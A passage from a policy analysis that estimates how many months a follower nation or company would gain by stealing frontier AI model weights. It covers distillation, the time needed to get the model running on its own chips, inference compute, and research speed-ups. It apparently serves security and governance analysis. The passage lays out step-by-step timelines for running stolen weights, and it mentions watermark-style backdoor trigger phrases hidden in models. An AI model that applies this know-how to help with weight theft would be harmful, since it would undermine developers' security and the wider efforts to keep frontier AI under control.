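Mahmood, writing for the America First Policy Institute, notes that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a few months since early 2025. He argues that a cycle of distillation followed by release explains this better than independent innovation, and that the American lead might be far larger than seven months without distillation. If he is right, the measured lag is a poor guide to *R* for any model that followers cannot query.

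A steady lag is also what a steady gap in computing power would produce. Suppose the leader has *k* times the follower's computing power, both use equally good algorithms, and effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows by a factor of *g* each year for both. The follower reaches the leader's present level when its own effective compute has grown *k* times, so:

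lag in months = 12 × ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

The lag stays constant as long as *k* and *g* do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, the rate equivalent to halving every eight months, then *g* is about 14, and a tenfold gap in computing power produces a lag of ten months. With Epoch's figure of a tenfold efficiency improvement a year, *g* is 50 and the lag is seven months.

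These numbers are rough. The tenfold gap is in particular companies' total spending on computing, and the gap in compute for a single training run may be smaller. The estimate also assumes equally good algorithms, which requires plenty of ordinary copying. Still, seven to ten months is close enough to the measured six months that distillation need not explain most of the pattern. Epoch AI likewise tentatively guesses that the capability gap has stayed roughly constant because the compute gap has.

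The gap has not been very steady. By SCSP's approximate figures from Epoch's index, it shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and then widened to nine by November 2025. SCSP cautions that convergence does not establish causation. Chinese models come closer to American models in science and programming than in abstract reasoning. That could reflect distillation, but CNAS notes that it could equally reflect a decision to spend scarce resources on commercially useful skills.

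Timing cannot show how followers catch up, because most forms of copying start when the leader releases a model. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, but its engineers could have started studying the model's public behaviour that day. Distillation probably shortens the lag, but a steady lag is weak evidence for that.

### If the leaders close the door

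The same formula gives a rough estimate of the lag if American companies blocked distillation. If distillation triples the follower's effective compute, in line with Epoch's "several times", losing it would add 12 × ln 3 ÷ ln *g* months to the lag, which is about three and a half months if *g* is 50 and five if it is 14. The six-month lag would become roughly nine and a half to eleven months. Ahmed warned of a slightly shorter lag, up to nine months, although that figure also allowed for tighter chip controls.

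Blocking distillation would roughly double the time that a theft saves, which would give followers a stronger reason to attempt one. If a thief needs two months to get a stolen model working, a theft on the day of release saves four months when *R* is six months, and seven and a half to nine months when *R* is nine and a half to eleven months.

Keeping the best models private would have a similar effect. Followers could not query a private model or test their own against it, and might not know what it can do. The GPT-3 period offers some evidence that secrecy slows followers. OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by about four months and DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by about nine, and Rethink Priorities thinks both delays probably slowed other developers significantly. But employees would still change jobs, and followers would still gain from cheaper training and their own research. *R* would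 therefore rise, but by fewer months than the leader kept its model private.

Toner warned the Senate that a narrow focus on distillation could distract from other threats, including hackers and insiders. The arithmetic here strengthens that warning, because better defences against distillation increase the gain from stealing the weights.

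## From a stolen file to a working model

Every month of absorption time, the *A* in the formula for time saved, reduces the thief's gain by a month. There is no public record of how long absorption takes for a stolen frontier model, but engineers do similar work whenever a company publishes the weights of a very large model, because they start with a file that someone else trained and have to get it working on their own machines.

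The two most useful cases are from 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in late April, has 1.6 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July, has 2.8 trillion. Outside companies ran both models on their servers on the day of release, but much of the work came before then, so the absorption time was longer than the release dates suggest.

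### The work before release day

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and held back the weights for 11 days. The developers of vLLM, free software that many companies use to run models, had suggested the delay so that they would have a fixed period to finish and test their support for K3 (vLLM, 2026). Engineers from Moonshot, Nvidia and AMD helped them. K3 needed changes to the core of the software because most of its layers keep a running summary of the text so far, while an ordinary model stores a record of every earlier word. Moonshot shared details of the design in advance and contributed the first version of the code.

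The hosting company Baseten also received the weights early. According to its *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*, Baseten's engineers first got the model to produce a word, then checked the quality of its answers, searched for good settings, made it faster and finally spread it across many machines.

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the model scored 93.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, close to Moonshot's own figure of 93.5%. So with the developer's help, outsiders could match the original's quality by release day, after at least 11 days of work and probably several weeks.

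DeepSeek V4 is more informative because DeepSeek helped some chipmakers and not others. It gave Huawei and other Chinese suppliers access several weeks early but gave Nvidia and AMD none, according to Firstpost's *DeepSeek sidelines Nvidia, AMD in latest AI model rollout* (2026), which cites Reuters. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also spent months rewriting parts of the model's code with Huawei and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* reports that an account linked to Chinese state television blamed this work for V4's late release.

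*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) measured how well DeepSeek V4 ran on each make of chip from the day of its release. The model worked immediately on Huawei's chips and on Nvidia's, even though Nvidia had no head start. However, the engineers who wrote the serving software had some help. In *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026), the LMSYS team behind one such program thanks DeepSeek for its collaboration.

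On AMD's MI355X chip, V4 Pro at first produced one or two tokens a second for each user, which is slower than most people read. AMD's engineers had raised its output more than a hundredfold by day 26, but in early June they still could not split the work of running the model across several AMD servers.

AMD's experience is the closest public example of getting a model working without advance help. Its engineers had the weights, a technical report and code that worked on another company's chips, and they needed about a month to make the model practical to use. A thief with the weights, the running code and a different make of chip would start in much the same position, but without the report.

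Chinese chipmakers are getting faster at supporting new models. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1 around the start of 2025, only Nvidia's chips could run them on the first day, according to Shan and colleagues. That September, Huawei's chips ran a new DeepSeek model on release day, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN*. By April 2026, chips from Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads could run DeepSeek's V4 on release day, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Huawei also announced support for Moonshot AI's K3 on the day it was released, according to 0dev's *Huawei Announces Day-Zero Ascend Support for Moonshot AI's 2.8T Kimi K3 Model*. These announcements show that the models run on the chips, but give little evidence of how fast or how reliably.

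### What a thief would have to do without

An open-weight release comes with documentation of the model's architecture. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, for example, gives the number of layers (93), their types and the rough size of everything inside them. According to the card, K3 has 896 *experts*, sub-networks that specialise during training, and uses 16 of them for each token.

A thief could recover some of this from the file. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks a thief could learn the architecture from the weights but not much else. The file normally lists each block of numbers with its size and often a descriptive name, so the layers and experts are easy to count. The sizes show little or nothing about other choices, such as how many experts the model uses at a time or the simple formula each layer applies to its results.

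A capable developer with the weights but not the code would plausibly need a few weeks to three months to work out the missing details of the design. In a forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant guessed anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the design contained. The upper figure is unlikely because it assumes a design with almost nothing in common with published models, and leading developers have learned a lot from the same research and from each other's former staff. The same participant expected a thief who could reach the weights to get important parts of the code as well, which would settle most questions about the design.

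The developer's help is harder to replace. Moonshot gave hosting companies a test suite that shows whether their copy of K3 behaves like the original, and Baseten's engineers used it throughout their work. They found that most faults came from the ordinary software that prepares the model's input and interprets its output, not from compressing the weights. A thief who got poor results would have no one to ask whether the fault lay in this software, the chips or the file.

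Mistakes can go unnoticed even with full documentation. Nvidia's serving program used 4,096 for an internal dimension that is 7,168 in V4 Pro. At first the program stopped with an error. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that raised the error without fixing the cause, and the program then produced corrupted answers. Nobody noticed for more than a week, and the fix came from outside analysts, Shan and colleagues.

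### How many chips the model needs

A thief also needs enough memory to hold the model. Each parameter takes up a certain number of bits, and there are eight bits in a byte, so:

memory for the weights = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 2.8 terabytes at eight bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at four. K3 uses four bits for most of its weights. The smallest number of chips that can hold a model's weights is their total size divided by the memory of one chip, rounded up.

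| Processor | Memory (GB) | Minimum at 8 bits | Minimum at 4 bits | Used for K3 in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 288 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 | 15 | 8 | 16 |
| Huawei, in an Atlas 800 A3 server | 64 | 44 | 22 | 64 |

The practical numbers are higher for several reasons. The real file is a little larger than 1.4 terabytes, partly because four-bit formats also store scaling factors. The version for Huawei's chips is 1.49 terabytes, according to vLLM's *Kimi-K3*, a guide to running the model on four Atlas servers. The processors also need memory for the text they are processing, and engineers usually divide a model evenly among groups of eight or sixteen processors. The Nvidia figures are for the smallest set-ups vLLM's developers support, while the Huawei figure is for a reference set-up and may not be the minimum. Huawei's count is of *logical processors*, which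 the software treats as separate chips.

Almost any serious AI company could obtain eight B300s. Even a model with 10 trillion parameters, which scaling01 repeats as the rumoured size of Anthropic's Mythos, would fit on 18 B300s at four bits per parameter or 35 at eight. Memory therefore does not stop a capable thief from running one copy, although serving many users or agents takes far more chips. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's announcement of the model, recommends groups of at least 64 chips for better efficiency.

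A stolen model may not tolerate compression to four bits as well as K3, which Moonshot trained for it from the first stage of fine-tuning. If the leader has not done the same, the thief might have to choose between a slightly less accurate model and twice as many chips.

### How long each step takes

The ranges below are estimates for a developer that already runs its own large models. They are based on the open-weight releases, with some time added because a thief would lack the help that came with those releases. The steps overlap, so the total time is shorter than the sum of the times for each step.

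| Step | Estimated time | What would make it slow |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the architecture | Days with the running code, 2 weeks to 3 months without | Many unpublished design features |
| Write or adapt the software that runs it | 1 to 6 weeks | Code that relies on the leader's internal systems |
| Fit it to the chips | 1 week to 4 months | Chips from a different maker |
| Rebuild the tools and agent software | 1 to 6 weeks | Undocumented input and output formats |
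| Test it | 2 to 6 weeks | No public version to compare it with |
| Decide whether to trust the file | 1 to 4 weeks | Military or intelligence uses |
| Adapt it to the thief's own uses | 2 weeks to 3 months | Further training |

The work needed to fit the model to the chips varies most. The leader's code may already suit the thief's chips, as DeepSeek's code suited Nvidia's chips. But if the code was written for Google's or Amazon's in-house chips and the thief has Huawei's, engineers would have to rewrite many of the small programs, called *kernels*, that carry out the model's arithmetic. Tuning also continues long after a model first works. Shan and colleagues found that better software alone raised V4 Pro's output per unit of electricity on Nvidia's B200 by about 70% in the six weeks after release.

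The agent software may be easier to replace. A model by itself only produces text, so it needs agent software to run commands, search files or browse the web. On Moonshot's in-house programming test, K3 scored 72.9 with Moonshot's agent program and 73.7 with Anthropic's Claude Code. On DeepSWE, another programming test, it scored 67.5 with Moonshot's program and 67.3 with a much simpler one. A thief could probably start with agent software it already has.

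The new combination still has to follow the model's conventions. Moonshot warned that K3's output could become "highly unstable" if the agent program does not pass all of the model's earlier reasoning back to it. K3 also sometimes writes tool requests in a form that its own software cannot read. Moonshot's customers can look up these problems, but a thief would have to find them by testing.

### Whether to trust the file

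An incomplete file is usually easy to spot, because the software either fails to load it or produces nonsense. Subtle damage is harder to identify. vLLM's set-up guide *Kimi K3*, which its developers were still revising in September, warns that one mismatched pair of settings on AMD chips can corrupt the output without causing an error. A thief who got slightly disappointing results could not tell at first whether the file or a setting was at fault.

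If the leader sells access to the stolen model, the thief can ask both versions the same questions and compare the answers. The thief can't do this with a model the leader only uses internally, so the newest and most valuable models would also take longer to check.

The developer might have altered the model deliberately. Banerjee suggests it could train the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, and later use the phrase to identify a stolen copy. The same technique could in principle hide a harmful response. A thief can test the model on millions of inputs and still miss the phrase. The thief might therefore start with work its staff can check, such as programming, and wait longer before using the model for weapons or intelligence analysis.

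### The cost of secrecy

Open-weight models improve quickly because anyone can work on them. When Moonshot published its kernel for K3's main type of layer, an independent programmer produced a faster version for an older Nvidia chip, and vLLM's engineers checked it on newer chips within a day. A thief cannot ask the public for that kind of help, and a secret project has fewer people to catch mistakes like the one in Nvidia's program.

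A small group can still do most of the work. Before releasing K3, Moonshot and vLLM's developers tested the full system with a few partners they had both approved, without distributing the weights widely. A Chinese developer could make a similar arrangement with a few of Huawei's engineers.

AI also makes secrecy easier because it reduces the number of people who need to know. Ben Bajarin, a technology analyst, told Reuters that AI coding tools had cut the time needed to fit software to a chip "from months to weeks", as Firstpost reports. Late in K3's development, Moonshot used an early version of the model for most of its kernel work. Since anyone can now download K3, a thief could use it to adapt the stolen model without telling anyone outside the project.

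Secrecy might add two to six weeks for a company that lets its best infrastructure engineers join the project. A state agency that kept the model away from the country's leading AI companies could lose several months, because those companies employ most of the people with the right experience. These are guesses, with no comparable case to check them against. Secrecy also reduces the benefit once the model works, because a company that hides the theft from most of its staff cannot let those employees use the model.

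### Three finishing lines

How long absorption takes depends on which of three milestones counts as the end. The first is *first output*, when the model gives sensible answers on the thief's own machines. The second is *reliable internal use*, when staff or agents can do real work with it every day. Absorption time, as defined here, ends at this milestone. The third is *use as a base for further training*, when the thief can run large training jobs on the model and expect it to improve.

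The estimates below assume that the thief has the running code and that it keeps the project fairly secret.

| Finishing line | Chips that the code already suits | Chips from another maker |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 2 days to 2 weeks | 2 to 8 weeks |
| Reliable internal use | 1 to 2 months | 2 to 4 months |
| Base for further training | 2 to 4 months | 4 to 9 months |

A thief without the code would need up to three months more for each. For a strong Chinese developer, a reasonable estimate of the time to reliable internal use is about two months, with a plausible range of one to four. AMD's engineers needed about a month working openly, and a thief would have less documentation and fewer colleagues. But most leading Chinese developers own some Nvidia chips and could start with those. The earlier examples also used two months, so a theft still saves about four months when *R* is six.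 If *R* were only three months and absorption took four, the theft would save nothing.

Further training takes longer because it is a harder engineering problem than running the model. A common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which includes a precise copy of the weights and a record of recent adjustments. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters would need about 45 terabytes, which would take at least 156 B300s, compared with five to hold the four-bit weights. Training only a small set of added weights needs much less memory but changes the model less.

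The software has to be more exact too. In trial-and-error training like DeepSeek's for R1, one program usually generates the attempts and another adjusts the weights, and small differences between the two programs can make training unstable. LMSYS's engineers had both programs working for DeepSeek V4 on release day, but they had to rebuild most of the model's operations. The training run they reported used the smaller version of V4, with 285 billion parameters, on 32 Nvidia GB300 chips.

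Chinese chips have been a further obstacle. In 2025 DeepSeek failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and had to delay it, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). By June 2026 the Chinese delivery company Meituan had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips (Fortune, 2026). But Meituan could design its model to suit the chips, which a thief cannot do with a stolen model.

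Moonshot's own progress gives a rough idea of how soon further training can improve a model. By November 2026, less than four months after K3's announcement, it had trained K3 further to produce Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 3.5 points higher on a test of Japanese financial knowledge (*JFinBench*, 2026). Moonshot had the training data, the code and the people who built K3, whereas a thief might have only the compressed weights that the leader uses to serve customers, without the more precise copy that is better for training.

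A follower six months behind has little time to benefit from training the stolen model further. If it needs four months before it can start training and another three to improve the model, it would have the improved version in month seven. By then its own programme would already have produced a model about as good as the stolen one, and its engineers would know their own model far better. Further training makes more sense for a thief that is at least a year behind and has enough chips and engineers to do it. A close follower would gain most by using the stolen model as it is, as early as possible.

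## How the thief's computing power limits the gain

Two developers with the same weights can get very different amounts of work out of them if one has many more chips. Chips limit how many copies of the model a developer can run at once and how long each copy can work on a task. In the earlier example, a Chinese follower six months behind took two months to get a stolen model working, so it could start using a model that good four months sooner. How much work it could then do with the model would still depend on its chips.

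### From chips to finished tasks

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that in autumn 2025 OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. GPT-5 needed roughly 100 to 600 billion arithmetic operations per token, so those chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate based on ChatGPT's traffic came to about 20 trillion a day.

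The next step is to divide by the tokens each task takes:

tasks finished per day = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens per task

GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a programmer an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million over an eight-hour day. On the tasks GPT-5 could do, OpenAI could therefore do as much work as a few million to a few tens of millions of people. Epoch's overall estimate was 7 million people, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

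A thief with few chips has to run fewer tasks or let the model reason for less time on each. On hard problems, shorter reasoning usually produces worse answers.

### Ord's argument

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that stolen weights lose value if AI progress comes increasingly from computation at the time of use. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, approximated the compute a model takes over its lifetime. Leaving out the later stages of training, the formula is:

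total compute ≈ *N* × *D* + *N* × *d* × *I*

*N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of tokens in the training data, *d* the number of answers the model gives and *I* the number of tokens per answer. The first term is the computing power used to train the model, and the second is the computing power used to run it. For a model like GPT-4, Ord put *D* at about 10 trillion and *I* at about 1,000, so running the model overtakes training in total computing power after 10 billion answers. At Epoch's estimate of 4 billion messages a day, ChatGPT would reach that number in two and a half days.

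A thief avoids the first term and pays the second. The share of the total that it avoids is:

*D* ÷ (*D* + *d* × *I*)

A thief who needs a million answers avoids 99.99% of the compute required to train the model and generate the answers, while one who needs 10 billion avoids half. If developers stop training larger models and instead make each answer 100 times longer, the thief who needs 10 billion answers avoids only 1%.

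In February 2025, Ord argued that heavier use of inference would reduce the value of securing weights. By October, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) had softened this to say that it would "somewhat" reduce that value, and had added an exception. Someone who wants excellent results on a few tasks, such as designing a weapon, doesn't need to run the model at scale, and longer reasoning makes more models good enough to be dangerous for that kind of use.

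Ord's argument is about cost and doesn't carry over directly to time. A follower that trains its own equal model also has to pay to run it. In the example, the thief would face the same running costs in month six without the theft, so the theft still brings the model forward by four months, but the running costs limit how much the thief can do in those months.

### How much comes from longer reasoning

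In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to measure how much of a reasoning model's improvement comes from longer reasoning. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with its assumed starting point, the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. Ord estimated how well Sonnet 3.7 would have scored with answers as short as the older model's, and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

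| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens on the MATH problems and more than ten times as many on the science questions. These results come from one pair of models that are now well over a year old, and two of the three tests are in mathematics, where extra reasoning helps most.

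Sonnet 3.7 could use such long reasoning because Anthropic had trained it to, and that ability is in the weights. A thief who has the weights pays only for the computing power to use it, so these results don't show that the weights contributed only the smaller share.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's analysis but notes that trial-and-error training also lets models do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of reasoning. Epoch is more sceptical of Ord's related estimate, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that such training needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in reasoning. Ord based that estimate mainly on an OpenAI chart with few data points and no numbers on the compute axis.

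Ord's scenario also requires training compute to stop growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found that the growth described earlier had continued, though it had limited data on closed models after early 2025. The plateau is therefore unproven, and a new model's weights would probably still give a follower much capability that it could not get by running an older model for longer.

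### The falling price of a given capability

Running costs might matter less if they fall quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from researchers at MIT, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about five- to tenfold a year. Epoch's rough estimate is the same. In its example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in a hard mathematics benchmark in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at a higher price per token. The total cost fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

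A thief would benefit from only part of this fall. Some of it comes from cheaper chips and better serving software, which help with any model. But much of it comes from newer models that are smaller or reason more concisely, and a stolen model stays the same size. The thief could train a smaller model on the stolen model's outputs, but that would use up some of the months gained by the theft.

Even at the full rate, prices would fall too slowly to make up for a shortage of chips within the four months that the theft in the example gains. A thief with a tenth of the chips it needs would have to wait 12 months if prices fell tenfold a year, and 17 months if they fell fivefold.

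### What American and Chinese developers have

Most estimates of computing power use *H100-equivalents*, which measure a group of chips by its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

According to the latest national shares in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 had ended up in the United States by October 2026, and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The United States therefore had about seven times as much of it as China, and all countries other than China combined had about nine times as much.

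These shares show where the chips are, but Chinese companies also rent computing abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports a count of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including chips in China, smuggled chips and access to Western cloud services. A second estimate, based on how much AI the country uses, came to 2.8 million, but other plausible assumptions about how many chips sit idle gave results from 1.9 to 5.6 million. In July 2026, ChinaTalk's founder, Jordan Schneider, put the rest of the world's computing advantage over China at ten or twelve to one in *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast.

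| Who has it | Date | What the figure counts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | End of 2025 | All AI chips sold | about 20 million |
| China | 2026 | Chips in China and rented abroad | 2.7 to 2.8 million |
| OpenAI | End of 2025 | Compute used for research, training and inference | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | The same | at least 1 million |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | August 2026 | Chips at one site | 81,000 |

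A thief is more likely to be one company than a whole country. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. It is therefore fairly generous to assume that a Chinese company has a tenth of the leader's computing power.

A government could do better by pooling chips, since China as a whole has more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 44% of its compute for inference in 2025, which would be roughly 750,000 H100-equivalents at the end of that year. The Horinger site, described in Epoch's *Huawei Horinger*, has about a tenth of that. OpenAI's compute has been growing three- or fourfold a year, so matching a tenth of its current inference compute would probably take three or four such sites.

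Measuring computing power in H100-equivalents may also overstate the thief's ability to run the stolen model. Running a model depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips, which the measure ignores. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. In China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* warns that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not reflect how they perform in practice.

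### A thief with a tenth of the leader's compute

Suppose the leader can produce 20 trillion tokens a day and the thief 2 trillion. Suppose also that each task would take a programmer a day and takes the model 4 million tokens, near the middle of Epoch's range for GPT-5. One copy of the model produces 4 million tokens a day, about 46 a second, so it finishes one task a day. Each owner can let the model reason ten times as long on the hardest problems.

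| | Leader | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 5 million | 500,000 |
| Tasks finished per day | 5 million | 500,000 |
| Tasks finished per day, reasoning ten times as long | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Time for 10,000 tasks | 1 day | 1 day |
| Time for 10,000 tasks, reasoning ten times as long | 10 days | 10 days |
| Time for 150 million tasks | 30 days | 300 days |

The thief is no slower than the leader on the small job because it has far more copies of the model than the job has tasks. The large job takes the leader one month and the thief ten, so the thief finishes 40% of it in the four months that the theft gains.

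The theft still lets the thief finish the large job four months sooner. With the stolen model, the thief starts in month two and finishes in month 12. Without it, the thief starts in month six with its own equally capable model and finishes in month 16.

That changes if the thief's own model is cheaper to run, which is likely because it is newer and its developer designed it for the chips available. If it does twice as much work on the same chips, the thief finishes in month 11 without the theft. With the theft, it switches to its own model in month six and finishes in month nine, so the theft saves two months. For any job still unfinished in month *R*:

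time saved = (*R* − *A*) × (speed of the stolen model ÷ speed of the thief's own equal model)

### The time saved for each use

Some uses are worthwhile only above a certain scale. If the thief will not have enough chips for such a use until month *K*, the stolen model is no help before then, and:

time saved = (the larger of *R* and *K*) − (the larger of *A* and *K*)

If *R* is six months and *A* is two, the theft saves four months if the thief has enough chips by month two, two months if it first has enough in month four, and nothing if it first has enough in month six or later. The table below assumes that the thief's capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, which is Epoch's figure for the world, although China's capacity is probably growing more slowly. The figure of 1,000 tokens a day for a casual user is ChinaTalk's assumption.

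| Use | Tokens per day | Share of the thief's capacity | Time saved (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 expert agents | 400 million | 0.02% | 4 |
| 100 expert agents, using 1,000 times as many tokens | 400 billion | 20% | 4 |
| 300 million people asking a few short questions | 300 billion | 15% | 4 |
| One million people, each with an agent working all day | 4 trillion | 200% | about 0.5 |
| Ten million people, each with an agent working all day | 40 trillion | 2,000% | 0 |

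A shortage of chips would hardly limit a thief who wants to run a few expert agents. A hundred agents would need only about ten H100-equivalents at GPT-5's efficiency, so the hardware that holds a large model in memory could probably run them too. Serving a whole population is harder, and the computing power required depends on how people use the model. The thief could answer simple questions for hundreds of millions of users, but giving ten million users agents that run all day would take twice the leader's capacity.

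For some expert work, though, the thief may not need the stolen model. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in reasoning improves results about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. At the growth rates used earlier for effective compute (14- to 50-fold a year), a follower six months behind could make up the difference by using about seven to 16 times as much reasoning on each task. The thief would have enough computing power to do this for a hundred agents, which would shrink the time saved by the theft towards zero. But this works only where longer reasoning keeps helping, and Ord notes that the gains often level off. The theft would still save the full four months on tasks that the thief's own models cannot do however long they reason, which may include the browser attacks that Kimi K3 failed in government tests.

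Automating AI research takes much more computing power, and no amount is obviously enough for the thief. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's coding agent produces 99.8% of the tokens generated there each week. In October 2026 Epoch found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. If that continued, a thief that could match this use in month two would need 16 times as much computing power to match it in month six.

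Research agents also need chips for their experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that in late 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run a million copies of an advanced model and 35% for large research experiments. A thief with a tenth as much compute could run 100,000 copies, but they would have a tenth of the leader's capacity to test their ideas. The thief would get automated researchers four months early, but in those months they would do only about as much work as the leader's do in 12 days.

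## When the stolen model speeds up AI research

If a stolen model helps the thief's engineers build their own next model sooner, they keep that progress after the stolen model is out of date. Using the stolen model to write software or look for security flaws benefits the thief only until its own programme produces an equally good model.

Banerjee sees the potential to speed up AI research as a good reason to steal an unreleased model. If such a model made AI research five times as fast, a country that was behind could use it in its own research and leapfrog the leader much more easily. If the model didn't speed up research, Banerjee thinks its weights may be worth less.

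### Position and speed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) calls the research speed-up the "AI R&D progress multiplier". With a multiplier of 1.5, a developer makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments but excludes progress from buying more chips.

Call the progress a leading developer would make in a month without AI an *ordinary month* of research. If a follower has *G* ordinary months to cover and covers *s* of them in each calendar month, it needs:

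calendar months = *G* ÷ *s*

A theft can lower *G* and raise *s*. Suppose a follower working at speed 1 is 18 ordinary months from some goal. It steals a model six ordinary months ahead of its own, takes two months to absorb it, and then works twice as fast.

| What the theft changes | Calculation | Months to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no theft) | 18 ÷ 1 | 18 |
| Position only | 2 + 12 ÷ 1 | 14 |
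| Speed only | 2 + 16 ÷ 2 | 10 |
| Position and speed | 2 + 12 ÷ 2 | 8 |

The thief's position changes only in the rows that assume it can build its next model directly on the stolen one. In the "speed only" row, the thief gets a capable assistant but learns nothing about how to build a successor, which is closer to what the weights alone provide.

The table overstates the theft's value because it assumes the follower would stay at speed 1 for 18 months without the theft. The follower would have its own equally good model in month six, which would double its speed and let it reach the goal in month 12. The theft therefore saves two months if it changes only the follower's speed, and four if it changes both.

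The saving from speed alone follows from the same reasoning. Let *s*₀ be the follower's speed before it has the model and *s*₁ its speed afterwards. The stolen model makes a difference only from the end of the absorption time, *A*, until the follower's own research reaches the same level. The lasting gain is:

(*R* − *A*) × (1 − *s*₀ ÷ *s*₁)

With the numbers above, the gain is 4 × (1 − ½), or two months. It can't exceed *R* − *A*, which is how much earlier the follower gets a model of that standard. But unlike the gain in the earlier examples, it doesn't disappear when the follower catches up with the stolen model.

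### When experiments are the bottleneck

Faster researchers still have to test their ideas, and that takes chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from an organisation that works on AI safety, suggests a rough formula:

research speed = labour speed^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour speed is how many times faster the staff would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it. If labour speed and experiment compute both rise tenfold, research goes ten times as fast. If only labour speed rises tenfold, research goes about 3.5 times as fast. Redwood is unsure of the exponents on labour speed and compute, and finds it somewhat plausible that either one is 0.7 and the other 0.3.

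The table below applies the formula to a thief whose staff work ten times as fast with the stolen model. A speed of 1 is the leader's pace without AI.

| Thief's experiment compute, compared with the leader's | Labour matters more (0.7 and 0.3) | Central case (0.55 and 0.45) | Experiments matter more (0.3 and 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Half | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| One tenth | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

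In the central case, a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips does research only slightly faster than the leader did without AI. The leader, using the same model, works at 3.5 times its speed without AI. If experiments matter more than Redwood thinks, the thief is slower than the leader was without AI.

The thief still does research much faster with the stolen model than it did before the theft. By the same formula, a developer with a tenth of the chips and no AI would work at a speed of about 0.35. Chinese developers have kept pace with much richer American ones because they can copy much of what they need. A faster research staff helps less with copying, since a follower can't copy a method before the leader has used it.

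A thief could run agents for its research staff fairly cheaply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of agent work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At $600 each, a thief with 300 researchers would use $180,000 worth a day. One OpenAI researcher in ten used more than $7,000 worth a day. A large AI company could afford even that for some of its staff, but it would find it much harder to get compute for experiments.

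### Calendar leads and capability leads

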